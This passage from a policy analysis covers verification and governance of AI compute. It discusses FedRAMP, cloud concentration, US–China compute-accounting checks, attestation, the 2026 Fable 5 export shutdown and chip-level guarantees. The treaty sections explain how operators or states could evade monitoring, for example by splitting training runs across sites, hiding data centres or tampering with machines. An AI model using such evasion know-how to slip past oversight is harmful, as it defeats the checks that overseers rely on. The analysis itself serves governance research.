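Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and has met the conditions. John Bergin, its main contact with the reviewers, said the reviewers had never set a standard for the diagrams. He also argued that FedRAMP should have accepted the findings of the outside assessors, whom it had accredited. Microsoft had hired and paid those assessors. A former reviewer said two of them had privately admitted they couldn't get all the information they needed. One, Kratos, denied that it would approve a product it had not fully examined.

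Microsoft's advantage here came from having important customers before the review ended, which made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse authorization. Compliance costs had little to do with it. A start-up with no federal customers could not have put officials in that position. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if it began licensing data centres when hospitals, banks and government departments already depended on them. It could reduce the problem by setting a firm deadline for the review and limiting new customers until the review ended.

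In 2025 the Trump administration arranged for agencies to get OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. ProPublica warns that agencies could again face much higher bills once they depend on the products. For now, though, an agency can try all three for less than $2, and two of the companies competing for its business, OpenAI and xAI, are not hyperscalers.

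### The case for a few large providers

A government may reasonably accept some concentration in return for better oversight. FedRAMP had about two dozen employees in early 2026, who would have about 43,200 hours a year between them if each worked 1,800. At 480 hours per review, examining five providers would take 2,400 hours and examining 100 would take 48,000, more than the entire staff would work in a year. Most reviews should be easier than GCC High's, but a regulator with a small budget can still examine five companies much more thoroughly than 100.

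A regulator may have less power over each cloud provider when there are only a few. If one of five providers fails an inspection, the other four may not have enough spare chips to take on its customers, and officials will hesitate to close it. In a market with 100 providers, those customers can move.

Security also has economies of scale. A specialist team that costs $10 million a year works out at $100,000 per customer for a provider with 100 customers, but $1,000 for one with 10,000. Model weights are valuable enough to attract foreign intelligence services, and a small provider may never be able to afford adequate defences against such attackers. Preventing that provider from hosting the most powerful models is an intended effect of a strict security rule.

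Size alone does not guarantee good security. In 2023 Chinese hackers used weaknesses at Microsoft to read senior American officials' email, and a federal review board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors. Tony Sager, a former computer scientist at the National Security Agency, told ProPublica that Amazon and Google had built their clouds from scratch, while Microsoft's relied on older software that was harder to separate into secure parts. The breach did not involve model weights, and small providers might have done worse. But it gives regulators good reason to inspect a large provider as carefully as a small one. One mistake at a large provider can also expose many customers at once.

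Governments can also exempt small companies. If the $10 million rule applied only to providers with at least $1 billion in revenue, none would pay more than 1 per cent of its revenue. A provider just below the threshold would have some reason to stay there, since crossing it would add $10 million to its costs, but officials could phase the duties in. For AI, governments could instead base the threshold on how much compute one customer uses, as Egan and Heim suggested. A small cloud company with ordinary business customers would then have no duties under the rule.

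An exemption does not help a company if its customers insist on approval anyway. After the GDPR, websites kept the vendors they trusted, and a bank might similarly use only licensed data centres, even for work the law exempts. Officials could let exempt companies apply voluntarily through a cheaper process, so that those with good security could prove it.

Inherited controls may also benefit the hyperscalers' competitors. OpenAI and Perplexity, which compete with Google's AI services, each had a FedRAMP authorisation for their AI products in May 2026. If an approved cloud lets more AI developers sell to hospitals and governments, customers could have more models to choose from, even with fewer clouds to run them on. Whether customers pay less overall depends on how much the approved clouds charge the developers.

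### How far the evidence applies to AI rules

None of these cases is close enough to AI to predict the size of the effect. FedRAMP covers one customer, the US government, which can change its own buying rules. The GDPR figures describe websites that could drop a vendor in minutes, while an AI developer may have a contract for billions of dollars. The rating agencies sold opinions and did not need data centres, as cloud providers do.

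The comparisons are more useful for judging a rule's design. A costly licence with no exemptions, slow approval and only one accepted verifier would have most of the features that helped incumbents elsewhere, while an inexpensive check that applied only to the largest training runs would have few of them. Evidence about company size is of little use in assessing the export rule of November 2026, which favours companies by nationality.

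Once an AI rule is in force, market shares alone will not settle the question. On the latest market shares, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together contribute 1,293 points to the concentration index:

26² + 19² + 16² = 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293

If a new rule moved three percentage points of the market from many small providers to Amazon, Amazon's contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise from 676 to 841, an increase of 165 points. According to Johnson and colleagues, American regulators use an increase of 100 points as a threshold for scrutinising mergers. But Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026 without any such rule, so a change of that size could easily have another cause.

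Better evidence would come from comparing providers just above and just below a threshold, before and after the duties begin. Researchers would need to know how many small providers applied for approval, how long they waited and how many gave up. They would also need the prices that approved and unapproved providers charged for the same chips. A regulator could collect most of this through its application forms, but it would have to start before the rule took effect. Johnson and colleagues had only one set of observations from before the GDPR deadline, which is partly why they could not say how much of the later recovery was due to the law.

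## Whether other governments would accept checks run on American clouds

A national regulator that doubts a cloud provider's records can demand documents, send inspectors or fine the company, but a foreign government usually can't. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, China could not search Microsoft's data centres in Virginia, and the United States could not search Alibaba's in Hangzhou. Each government would receive reports from a company that obeys the other government's laws and builds its own AI models.

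A domestic regulator uses a cloud provider to catch developers who break the rules, but under a treaty the United States itself might also break the rules and expect Microsoft to keep quiet about it.

Allied governments have less reason to fear false records. They mostly worry that American officials could read their data or cut off a service they depend on.

### A US–China limit on training runs

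Suppose the two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10^27 operations to train a model. Suppose also that Microsoft reports that 500,000 H100 chips in one data centre ran for 100 days, a total of 1.2 billion chip-hours, and that nearly all of them were used to answer customers' questions.

China would not have to check every hour. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the other side confirms enough entries to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. At an H100's top speed of about 10^15 operations per second, that run would take:

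10^27 ÷ 10^15 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 278 million chip-hours

China would therefore have to confirm at least 922 million of the 1.2 billion chip-hours, or 77 per cent. But developers rarely get close to top speed. At 40 per cent of top speed, the run would take 694 million chip-hours, so China could stop after confirming 42 per cent of the total.

Someone also has to add up the unexplained hours at different sites. Three data centres with 200 million unexplained hours each would pass if checked separately, but together they could complete the run at 46 per cent of top speed. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to spread its training in this way, so they think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

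Before relying on a provider's report, each government would have to believe several things:

| What the report has to get right | China's doubts about Microsoft | America's doubts about Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| It covers all the relevant chips | Classified American projects may be missing | Military data centres and smuggled chips may be missing |
| The usage records are accurate | Microsoft keeps the records, trains models and has invested in OpenAI | Alibaba keeps the records and trains the Qwen models |
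| The hardware evidence is genuine | American chipmakers hold the signing keys | A Chinese chipmaker may hold the keys |
| The company would admit a violation | American secrecy law might forbid it | Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work |

Microsoft could report every commercial job accurately and still mislead China, because American companies are not allowed to disclose classified work. The treaty would need a separate procedure for military sites, or China would have to accept that it could not see them.

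A Chinese provider would have an unusual reason to leave any smuggled Nvidia chips out of its count, because declaring them would give American officials evidence of the smuggling. Getting an accurate one might therefore require an amnesty. Chinese companies also need official approval before they give data stored in China to foreign courts or police. A treaty could grant approval in advance, but the United States would have to trust China not to withdraw it.

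China would depend more on American providers than the United States would on Chinese ones. Some Chinese developers have trained models on rented chips in South-East Asia, and where an American company owns the chips, American officials can ask that company for records. The leading American developers rent from American companies, so China has no comparable source of records. It would probably ask for more inspections in return.

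Attestation, a chip's signed statement about its software, would reduce these doubts less than it does at home. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers confidential computing probably good enough for ordinary commercial models. But its designers did not build it to withstand a great power, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to expect it to hold if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Microsoft would also have the machines in its own building, and American intelligence agencies might help it break the protection.

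### What treaty researchers ask of data-centre operators

Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have all studied how states could check compliance with an AI agreement. They generally treat data-centre operators as parties under inspection. Operators supply information and give access to their machines, but the other side must be able to catch them if they lie.

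| Task | Who does it in these designs |
|---|---|
| Declare the chips and what they did | The operator, or its government |
| Run the AI work | The operator |
| Count chips and watch the building | Inspectors, with cameras and other sensors |
| Repeat a sample of the declared work | A data centre that both sides trust |
| Judge whether the work broke the rules | The other state or a third party, using agreed tests |

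*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), starts from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspections. It divides verification into checking that declared work followed the rules and checking that nobody did undeclared work. A cloud provider's logs are useful mainly for the first check. Even for known data centres, someone other than the provider has to establish that the logs account for all the chips' time, and the logs do not cover data centres that the provider does not run.

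This limits how much improving the logs could help. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a false log but only a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a government that wanted to cheat would build the hidden data centre. Raising the chance of catching a false log to 99 per cent would then barely matter. Baker and colleagues also describe a cheat who picks the weakest part of the system, but they add that a cheat could combine small violations of several kinds.

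They propose six layers of checks. One uses security features in the chips. Two use separate devices, one to intercept the data that chips exchange and the other to measure things such as electricity use. The remaining three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes could start soonest because they need no new technology, but they may not work if few people know about a violation and all of them are loyal.

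Lennart Heim co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 study that suggested cloud providers could verify customers' claims for a regulator. The two are consistent, because the 2024 proposal assumed a government with legal power over the provider. Baker and colleagues leave open which organisations should carry out the checks between states, so they do not rule out hiring a cloud company for some of the work.

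The Oxford study gives the operator more control over its own machines. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest a procedure that would work like this for the Microsoft data centre:

1. Both governments inspect the hardware and then monitor it, so that nobody can secretly add or rewire machines.
2. While the chips work, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix the content of the data without revealing it. China receives the strings immediately.
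3. Later, Microsoft takes the full records to a neutral data centre. Software there confirms that they match the strings.
4. The software then runs China's tests on the records. Both sides learn the results, but China does not see the records and Microsoft does not see the tests.
5. The neutral data centre deletes the records.

Microsoft would keep its chips and its secrets but could not rewrite its records later. China would not have to take the company's word for anything it could test this way. But the commitments prove only that the records are unchanged. If a second set of chips produced no commitments, only the physical inspection could reveal those chips.

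Harack and colleagues also doubt that rival states would trust new security features inside AI chips. An advanced chip is too complex for an outsider to check completely without destroying it, and designers such as Nvidia and Huawei guard the details. Harack and colleagues prefer simpler devices attached to the network, which the two sides could inspect or even manufacture together. These might take months to deploy, whereas new chips would take years. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) supports joint development because it builds trust in the result, but warns that collaboration could expose sensitive information or advance a rival's capabilities.

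MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), leaves operators much less freedom. They would have to accept continuous on-site checks, including by inspectors, and a central technical body would coordinate re-running declared work. If the checks could not give enough assurance that chips were not doing forbidden work, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This standard is very demanding, but it fits a treaty premised on the view that premature superintelligence would be catastrophic.

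Most of this equipment does not exist yet, or at least has not been tested against a determined state. The Oxford researchers think a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable. Baker and colleagues also call for substantial research progress before states rely on the hardware layers.

### Why a provider might want the work

A provider would have a strong reason to cooperate if doing so kept foreign inspectors away from trade secrets. If Microsoft could satisfy China with commitments and automated tests, no Chinese official would have to read its customers' code. Human inspectors can't erase what they have seen, so Harack and colleagues consider restrictions on them, from a ban on working for governments or AI companies for some years to living in an isolated facility. They judge the most extreme version unworkable in most cases.

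A provider could also sell the equipment and services the checks require. Harack argues that one set of tools could prove compliance with company standards, national law and a treaty, which would reduce costs. According to Baker and colleagues, the United States might replace some bans on whole countries with narrower rules if it could verify how foreign customers used exported chips. American companies could then sell more abroad.

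But the work could be expensive for providers. If inspectors ordered a provider to switch off 100,000 chips that it normally rented for $2 an hour each, it would lose $4.8 million a day in revenue. A provider that vouched for its customers might face lawsuits or penalties if one of them broke the treaty. Foreign customers might also leave. A Brazilian company would have good reason to object if Amazon reported the company's work to the American and Chinese governments, even if the treaty limited those reports to very large jobs.

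These incentives could lead a provider to favour checks it runs itself, because such checks bring in revenue and let it decide what outsiders see. A rival state would want checks that the provider does not control. The network devices in the Oxford and RAND designs are a possible compromise, since the provider would keep its machines but the rival state would have helped to approve the devices.

Harack and colleagues mention that Microsoft and Huawei have already let foreign officials examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. Huawei opened a centre for this in Britain in 2010. British security officials supervised its work, and its oversight board reported publicly on serious flaws in Huawei's software engineering. In 2020 the government nevertheless ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions had forced Huawei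 to change its chip suppliers, and officials no longer thought they could manage the security risk. The inspections had given Britain useful information about Huawei, but they could not protect it from the effects of American sanctions.

### When Washington withdrew two models

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to disable two AI models, cutting off access around the world. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier and was offering the more powerful Mythos 5 to selected customers. The order was over a disputed jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026).

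The order used export law and applied to foreigners everywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Telecompaper's *Anthropic withdraws top AI models after US security objections* reports that Anthropic said it had to block everyone to comply. Anthropic's other models stayed available. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July. The public had been without Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

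European politicians from across the political spectrum treated this as a warning about relying on American technology. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) had the phrase "wake-up call" in its headline. Nolan reports that one French politician compared the shutdown to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and that a British lawmaker said hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight.

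Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was more measured. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they did not learn from the episode and diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, according to Fortune's *Canadian PM warns US restrictions on Anthropic show danger* (2026). Carney, who ran Canada's central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, compared reliance on a few AI models to the risks that built up before that crisis, according to Stan (2026), in *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

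A few days later, at a private lunch with President Trump and other leaders at the G7 summit, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada agreed, but the meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada's two positions are compatible, since a country can want common rules without wanting to depend on American companies to apply them.

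Microsoft's Brad Smith thought foreign governments had misread the order. He told Nolan that officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market for everyone, and had turned to export law only after it refused. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, also thought Europe had mistaken a security measure for a hostile act. Still, Smith accepted that the concern was real. He said people would not buy American services without "continuity of supply", and that the industry and Washington needed to provide it.

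Smith's explanation may reassure an ally about American motives, but a hospital in London would have lost access whatever the motive. His account also confirms that officials could remove a product worldwide after the company had declined to do so voluntarily. Some legal experts doubt that the order would have survived a court challenge, but a customer could not have waited for a judgment. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that developers are exposed too, because until Congress acts, the government can suspend their main products with little warning.

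The order was directed at a developer and did not shut down any cloud. It also is not evidence of whether a provider would falsify records. But if a treaty depended on a verifier in an American cloud, a similar order could interrupt the checks. A customer that lost access to Microsoft's attestation service might also be unable to restart its own AI system, because some protected virtual machines on Azure can't start until that service has approved them.

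### What a sovereign cloud transfers

American providers already sell "sovereign" cloud services to customers who worry about foreign control. The term can mean anything from keeping data in a particular region to running a system with no connection to the provider.

Microsoft offers several versions. Its *Navigating digital sovereignty at the frontier of transformation* (2026) describes the company's EU Data Boundary, under which Microsoft stores and processes data for its cloud services in the EU and the European Free Trade Association countries, such as Norway. In February 2026 Microsoft expanded a service that lets customers run important systems without any connection to the company. In March, less than three months before the Anthropic order, it said customers wanted to know how important systems would run if "policy conditions change with little warning".

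Amazon and Google have their own offers, some of them through European partners:

| Arrangement | Example | What the customer gains | What stays in American hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stays in the region | Microsoft's EU Data Boundary | Local storage and processing | Microsoft runs the service |
| Separate European division | AWS European Sovereign Cloud, in Germany | Local staff and separate infrastructure | Amazon owns the division |
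| European company in charge | S3NS, controlled by the French company Thales | A European operator | Google supplies the cloud software |
| Disconnected system | Microsoft's disconnected operations | The system keeps running without a link to Microsoft | Microsoft supplies the software and updates |

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the provider stores the data abroad, for example in Frankfurt. The provider can challenge some orders in court. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked a Microsoft executive to guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent. Testifying under oath, the executive could not give that guarantee, but said that such a transfer had never happened.

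Encryption is a better protection against disclosure if the customer keeps the keys outside the provider's control, because the provider can then hand over only unreadable data. It does not protect the customer from losing the service. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise is useful, but Microsoft would still have to obey the order if it lost, and perhaps while it waited for a ruling.

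A disconnected system offers the most protection against a sudden cut-off because it would keep working for a time after an American export ban. It might eventually need security updates, new licences or replacement chips that the ban covered. European-run services such as S3NS have a similar weakness because they depend on a steady supply of software from the United States.

The disconnected version is also the least useful for checking compliance from outside. A provider that can't see a customer's machines can't measure how long they ran or notice when the customer starts a very large training run. If France wanted an AI system beyond Microsoft's reach and the United States wanted Microsoft to report on it, one of them would have to give way, or French officials would have to do the checking themselves.

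Allies may still accept American technology for limited tests. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined jointly approved code and ran it on data they kept private from one another. The British institute did not have to rely on Anthropic's description of the result. A demonstration with willing partners is much easier than an inspection of a rival, but Britain and the United States would not need the same safeguards as the United States and China.

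### The EU's plans for cloud sovereignty

The EU has moved furthest in its own purchasing. In October 2025 the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework to compare suppliers for contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. The Commission grades suppliers on eight objectives, including their exposure to foreign law, who operates the service and where the technology comes from. The grades run from no sovereignty to full European control, so an American company can raise its grade by having a European partner run part of the service.

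Rules for the wider market have been harder to agree on. An early draft of an EU security certificate for cloud services would have reserved its highest level for providers headquartered in Europe and immune to foreign law. Like the American chip rule of November 2026, this requirement would have favoured companies by nationality. France supported the idea, but several other countries feared higher prices and less choice, and drafts in 2024 dropped it.

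In 2025 the Commission also announced plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and encourage public bodies to use secure European services. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to such a law, which often takes more than a year, and building the data centres takes even longer.

More European cloud capacity would give governments an alternative if they lost access to an American cloud, but it would not by itself give them independent evidence about AI. A French-owned provider using Nvidia chips would still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values to check the chips' attestations. It might also need an American export licence if the United States withdrew the favourable treatment that most European countries now receive.

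## Rules that do not depend on one company's platform

Suppose a mid-sized cloud company in Belgium owns 4,096 Nvidia B200 chips. It builds no AI models itself, but a customer wants to train one on all of the chips for 100 days. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips would perform about 3.2 × 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. At an illustrative €3 per chip-hour, the order would be worth nearly €30 million.

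The AI Act puts its duties on the developer. Suppose a later rule also required the host to show how much compute the customer used, that the customer ran the required safety tests, and that nobody could copy the weights. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could offer their own attestation products as evidence. The Belgian company would need another way to produce that evidence, or it would lose the order to one of those three.

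### A verifier that does not sell cloud services

The regulator, or an independent body it appoints, could check the attestations itself without writing all the software. The open-source project Veraison supplies components for this, as Arm's *Deploying Veraison on AWS* explains. The project began partly because the cost of building a trustworthy verification service from scratch is a "notable barrier to entry", according to Arm's *Project Veraison* (2021). NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a design for protected AI programs that also works with an outside verifier such as Trustee.

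An independent verifier is less useful if it can't inspect the software underneath the customer's program. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined the protected virtual machines that the three largest clouds sold at the time:

| Service | Could an outsider rebuild the firmware and check its fingerprint? | Other limits on an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, AMD processors | No | Microsoft's software requests the hardware report at start-up and stores it, so a verifier cannot add a fresh nonce |
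| Amazon, AMD processors | Yes | Amazon's own tool changes the operating system image before launch, and the hardware report does not cover that image |
| Google, AMD processors | No | The hardware report does not cover the operating system |
| Google, Intel processors | No | Google's firmware records the later measurements |

A regulator could therefore replace Microsoft's verifier and still have to trust Microsoft about the firmware. Eisoldt and colleagues concluded that none of these services let a customer trust the chipmaker alone. Microsoft was working on an open-source version of one hidden layer, so its service may have improved since.

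The Belgian company could do better than all three by running open-source firmware, as Amazon does, and having that firmware measure the operating system, so that the hardware report covers both. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) argues that a verifier needs open formats, and preferably open-source code, at every step to avoid trusting the cloud provider blindly. It adds that national cybersecurity agencies have recently made similar recommendations. A small company might meet that standard sooner than a hyperscaler with years of private code.

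The lowest layers would still be closed. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) accepts that users have to trust AMD or Intel for the code inside the processor, but points out that this code is the same for every buyer, so a cloud provider can't alter it to attack one customer. This protection could still fail if the chipmaker and the provider worked together. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also assumes that the provider will not physically attack its own machines. The Belgian company has no model of its own to protect, but it might tamper with its machines to keep a €30 million customer, so the regulator should also inspect the building.

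Independent verifiers can also exclude unfamiliar hardware. Each new type of chip needs its own code for reading the evidence, which adds to the code the verifier has to trust. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes that the evidence identify a small program for checking it, which the verifier downloads and runs. A new chipmaker would not have to wait for every verifier to add support, although someone would still have to decide which programs to trust.

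### Several ways to prove the same thing

A rule that names a product guarantees its seller a market. The law could instead specify what the evidence must show and accept any method that shows it. For the Belgian run, it might require a 95 per cent chance of detecting a false training record if at least 5 per cent of the record is false.

Attestation might meet that standard. So might re-running part of the work, one of the methods Scher and Thiergart consider for checking a treaty. Suppose the developer divides the record of the run into 10,000 segments, and the regulator picks 60 at random and repeats them on machines it trusts. If 5 per cent of the segments are false, the chance of finding at least one is:

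1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent

Those 60 segments are 0.6 per cent of the run and would cost about €180,000 to repeat at the same price per chip-hour. If only 1 per cent of the segments were false, the chance of detection would fall to 45 per cent, and the regulator would need to repeat about 300 segments to raise it back to 95 per cent. The developer would also have to bring its weights and data to the regulator's machines. Different chips can also give slightly different results even when nobody has cheated.

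A developer with its own data centre could use the same methods without hiring a cloud provider. It would still need someone independent to choose the segments and confirm that they account for all the chips' time.

A regulator taking this approach risks checking for a familiar technology without checking the result. Eisoldt and colleagues describe how gematik, a German certification body for digital health services, requires protected hardware for systems such as electronic patient records. The cloud provider must be technically unable to profile users or reach the encryption keys. They conclude that the large clouds' standard products contained the required type of hardware but left the provider with more control than the rule was meant to allow.

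The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, accepts several methods for a narrower purpose. It would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether someone has diverted them to a prohibited country. The version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic site visits. But the Commerce Department would choose among them, so companies might end up with only one option. Rehman also objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand.

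Officials also need reliable advice on which methods are possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip-export bills, probably including this one, to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

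An open-ended rule can also favour large companies, because they can afford lawyers and engineers to argue that an unusual method is good enough. The regulator could help smaller companies by publishing at least one complete method that it will always accept, with a list of free software and an estimate of the cost.

### Smaller duties and a shared customer check

A regulator can scale duties to the size of the provider or to the size of the job. The Belgian company is small for its industry, but its customer's training run isn't. An exemption for small providers would leave this run unchecked, so a threshold based on the job makes more sense for the safety tests. The regulator could still charge small providers lower fees and give them longer to set up.

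It could also exempt sites that lack the chips for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could confirm the number and type of chips, and that most ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips would need no monitoring. The exemption becomes riskier as developers get better at training across several sites.

Small providers could share a service that identifies customers. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information, and this service would also carry out the checks. A customer would submit its documents once, the service would trace the customer's owners, and each provider would receive a signed and dated confirmation. A partial precedent is the registry run by Swift, the cooperative behind international payment messages, where a bank can post its own documents for other banks to consult.

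The Commerce Department's estimate of 274 hours to set up a customer identification programme gives a rough idea of the savings. Forty providers working separately would need 10,960 hours. If a joint programme took 1,000 hours to build and 40 hours for each provider to join, the total would be 2,600 hours. Each provider would save about 209 hours, or roughly $21,000 at $100 an hour, which is small next to a €30 million order. The larger benefit would come from a specialist team that could trace a customer's owners through several countries, which a small cloud company may be unable to do.

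A shared service would also spread its mistakes. If it wrongly rejected a developer, 40 providers might turn the developer away on the same day. Customers would therefore need a quick way to appeal, and a provider should be free to do its own check instead. It also matters who owns the service, because if Amazon ran it, Amazon's smaller competitors would be telling Amazon who their customers were.

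The checks would be most useful if other countries accepted them. Egan and Heim want an international body for compute modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets 40 recommendations on money laundering that its members put into national law. They also cite an estimate that compliance cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. A shared service for AI should keep its list of questions short to limit such costs.

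### Checks in the chip, and dependence on Nvidia

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof case. The second processor would monitor all data going in and out of the chip. It could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, without revealing the exact figure. It could also enforce rules by stopping the chip. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its signing key.

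The design would be open source, so buyers would not have to trust one company's description of it. The supply chain would also need monitoring, because a published design does not prove that the factory followed it. In their report, commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security.

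The system would also give a lot of power to whoever controls the updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might require new firmware every three months and block the chip without it. The chip's owner or a group of states acting jointly could set the rules. If a government or manufacturer had sole control, it could stop the Belgian company's business by withholding one update. Petrie and colleagues discuss baseline rules that would permanently allow certain kinds of work, which could limit this power.

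With existing hardware, the Belgian company already depends on Nvidia. Nvidia lets developers use its attestation tools for free but requires a paid licence for commercial use (NVIDIA, 2026). Companies that include the tools in a commercial service must keep usage records until at least three years after their subscription ends, and Nvidia may audit those records. Even a public verifier running free software would need Nvidia's fingerprints of approved software and the Nvidia service that reports whether a chip's certificate is still valid.

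The terms give the cloud company's customers some protection, because the company may not stop them from using Nvidia's tools directly. Nvidia also supplies software for keeping local copies of the fingerprints and certificate data. A regulator could probably use these to keep working through a short interruption, but the copies would gradually go out of date.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would also require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the location and identity of chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool is free and open source. The Belgian company would have to install it, but CoreWeave, an American competitor in which Nvidia has invested, would not. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a similar condition in that region, where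 cloud companies reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

Checks in the chip move some of the dependence from the cloud provider to the chipmaker. But a customer on Azure already relies on Nvidia for evidence about its GPUs, as well as on Microsoft. An independent verifier reduces the dependence on Microsoft without adding to the dependence on Nvidia, though the customer still has to trust Microsoft's firmware. A chip that can shut itself down on someone else's instructions, however, gives the manufacturer or a government a new way to interrupt work. Customers can avoid Nvidia by using Google's or Amazon's own AI chips, but then they depend on one company as both chipmaker and cloud provider.

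Separate monitoring devices, such as the traffic recorders and power sensors that Baker and colleagues propose, would depend less on the chipmaker. Signs of undeclared work might include unusually high power use, declared jobs that run too slowly, or an unexpected physical signature.

For example, if each B200 draws about 1 kilowatt, the Belgian company's 4,096 chips should draw about 4.1 megawatts. A reading of 5 megawatts for the chips alone would leave 0.9 megawatts unexplained, enough to power roughly 900 more chips. The regulator could learn this from a meter without Nvidia's help. But the meter could not show whether the developer had run a safety test, and the more capable devices still need development and testing.

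### Portable records and separate compliance staff

An approval is easier to move if the customer holds a complete copy of the evidence. For the Belgian run, the copy should include the model's fingerprint, the test program and result, the signed attestation, and the certificates and reference values that were valid on the day of the run. It should also state which legal requirement each item satisfies. EU law already helps customers take their data with them, but regulators would need to specify what the copy must contain and agree to accept evidence produced on another cloud.

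Making records portable takes little extra work if providers design them this way from the start. Security assessments are less portable, since a developer that moves from Belgium to Ireland still needs someone to inspect the Irish building. The regulator could at least accept the existing tests of the model and reassess only what has changed.

Access to certification also needs rules. The regulator could publish its criteria, fees and deadlines, explain refusals, and let companies appeal to someone else. If a private company ran the verifier, it should have to accept evidence from competitors' machines at the same price and speed as evidence from its own. Otherwise Microsoft, for example, could approve Azure customers in a day and leave the Belgian company's customer waiting for a month.

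The third duty would keep a provider's compliance staff apart from its AI business. If Google checked Anthropic's training run, the staff involved would report only to the regulator and a senior compliance officer, and the Gemini team would have no access to their files. Such separation is hard to achieve. In Britain, the telephone company BT set up Openreach in 2006 as a separate division to give competitors fair access to its network. Ten years later the regulator, Ofcom, found that BT still had too much influence over Openreach's decisions and pushed BT to make Openreach a legally separate company.

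Separating only the compliance team from the AI business would also leave some of the most useful information unprotected. Google's sales and planning staff already know how many chips Anthropic rents because they have to supply them. The duty would have to cover those staff too, or Google's AI business could learn from invoices what the compliance team was not allowed to reveal. The Belgian company has no AI business to separate, so making it hire a second set of staff would only add to its costs. The duty should therefore apply only to providers that build AI models or own large stakes in companies that do.

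### What the Belgian company would still have to buy

With all these choices in place, the company would need the following for the training run:

| What it needs | From whom | Who could refuse it | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia and a server maker | Nvidia, the server maker or the US government | Another chipmaker, after adapting the software |
| Commercial licence for GPU attestation | Nvidia | Nvidia | Re-running and inspection, if the law accepts them |
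| Processors with protected memory | AMD or Intel | The manufacturer or the US government | The other manufacturer |
| A check of the attestations | The regulator's verifier | The regulator | A commercial verifier such as Intel's |
| A check of the customer | The shared service | The service | Its own check |
| A security assessment | An accredited assessor | The assessor or the regulator | Another assessor |

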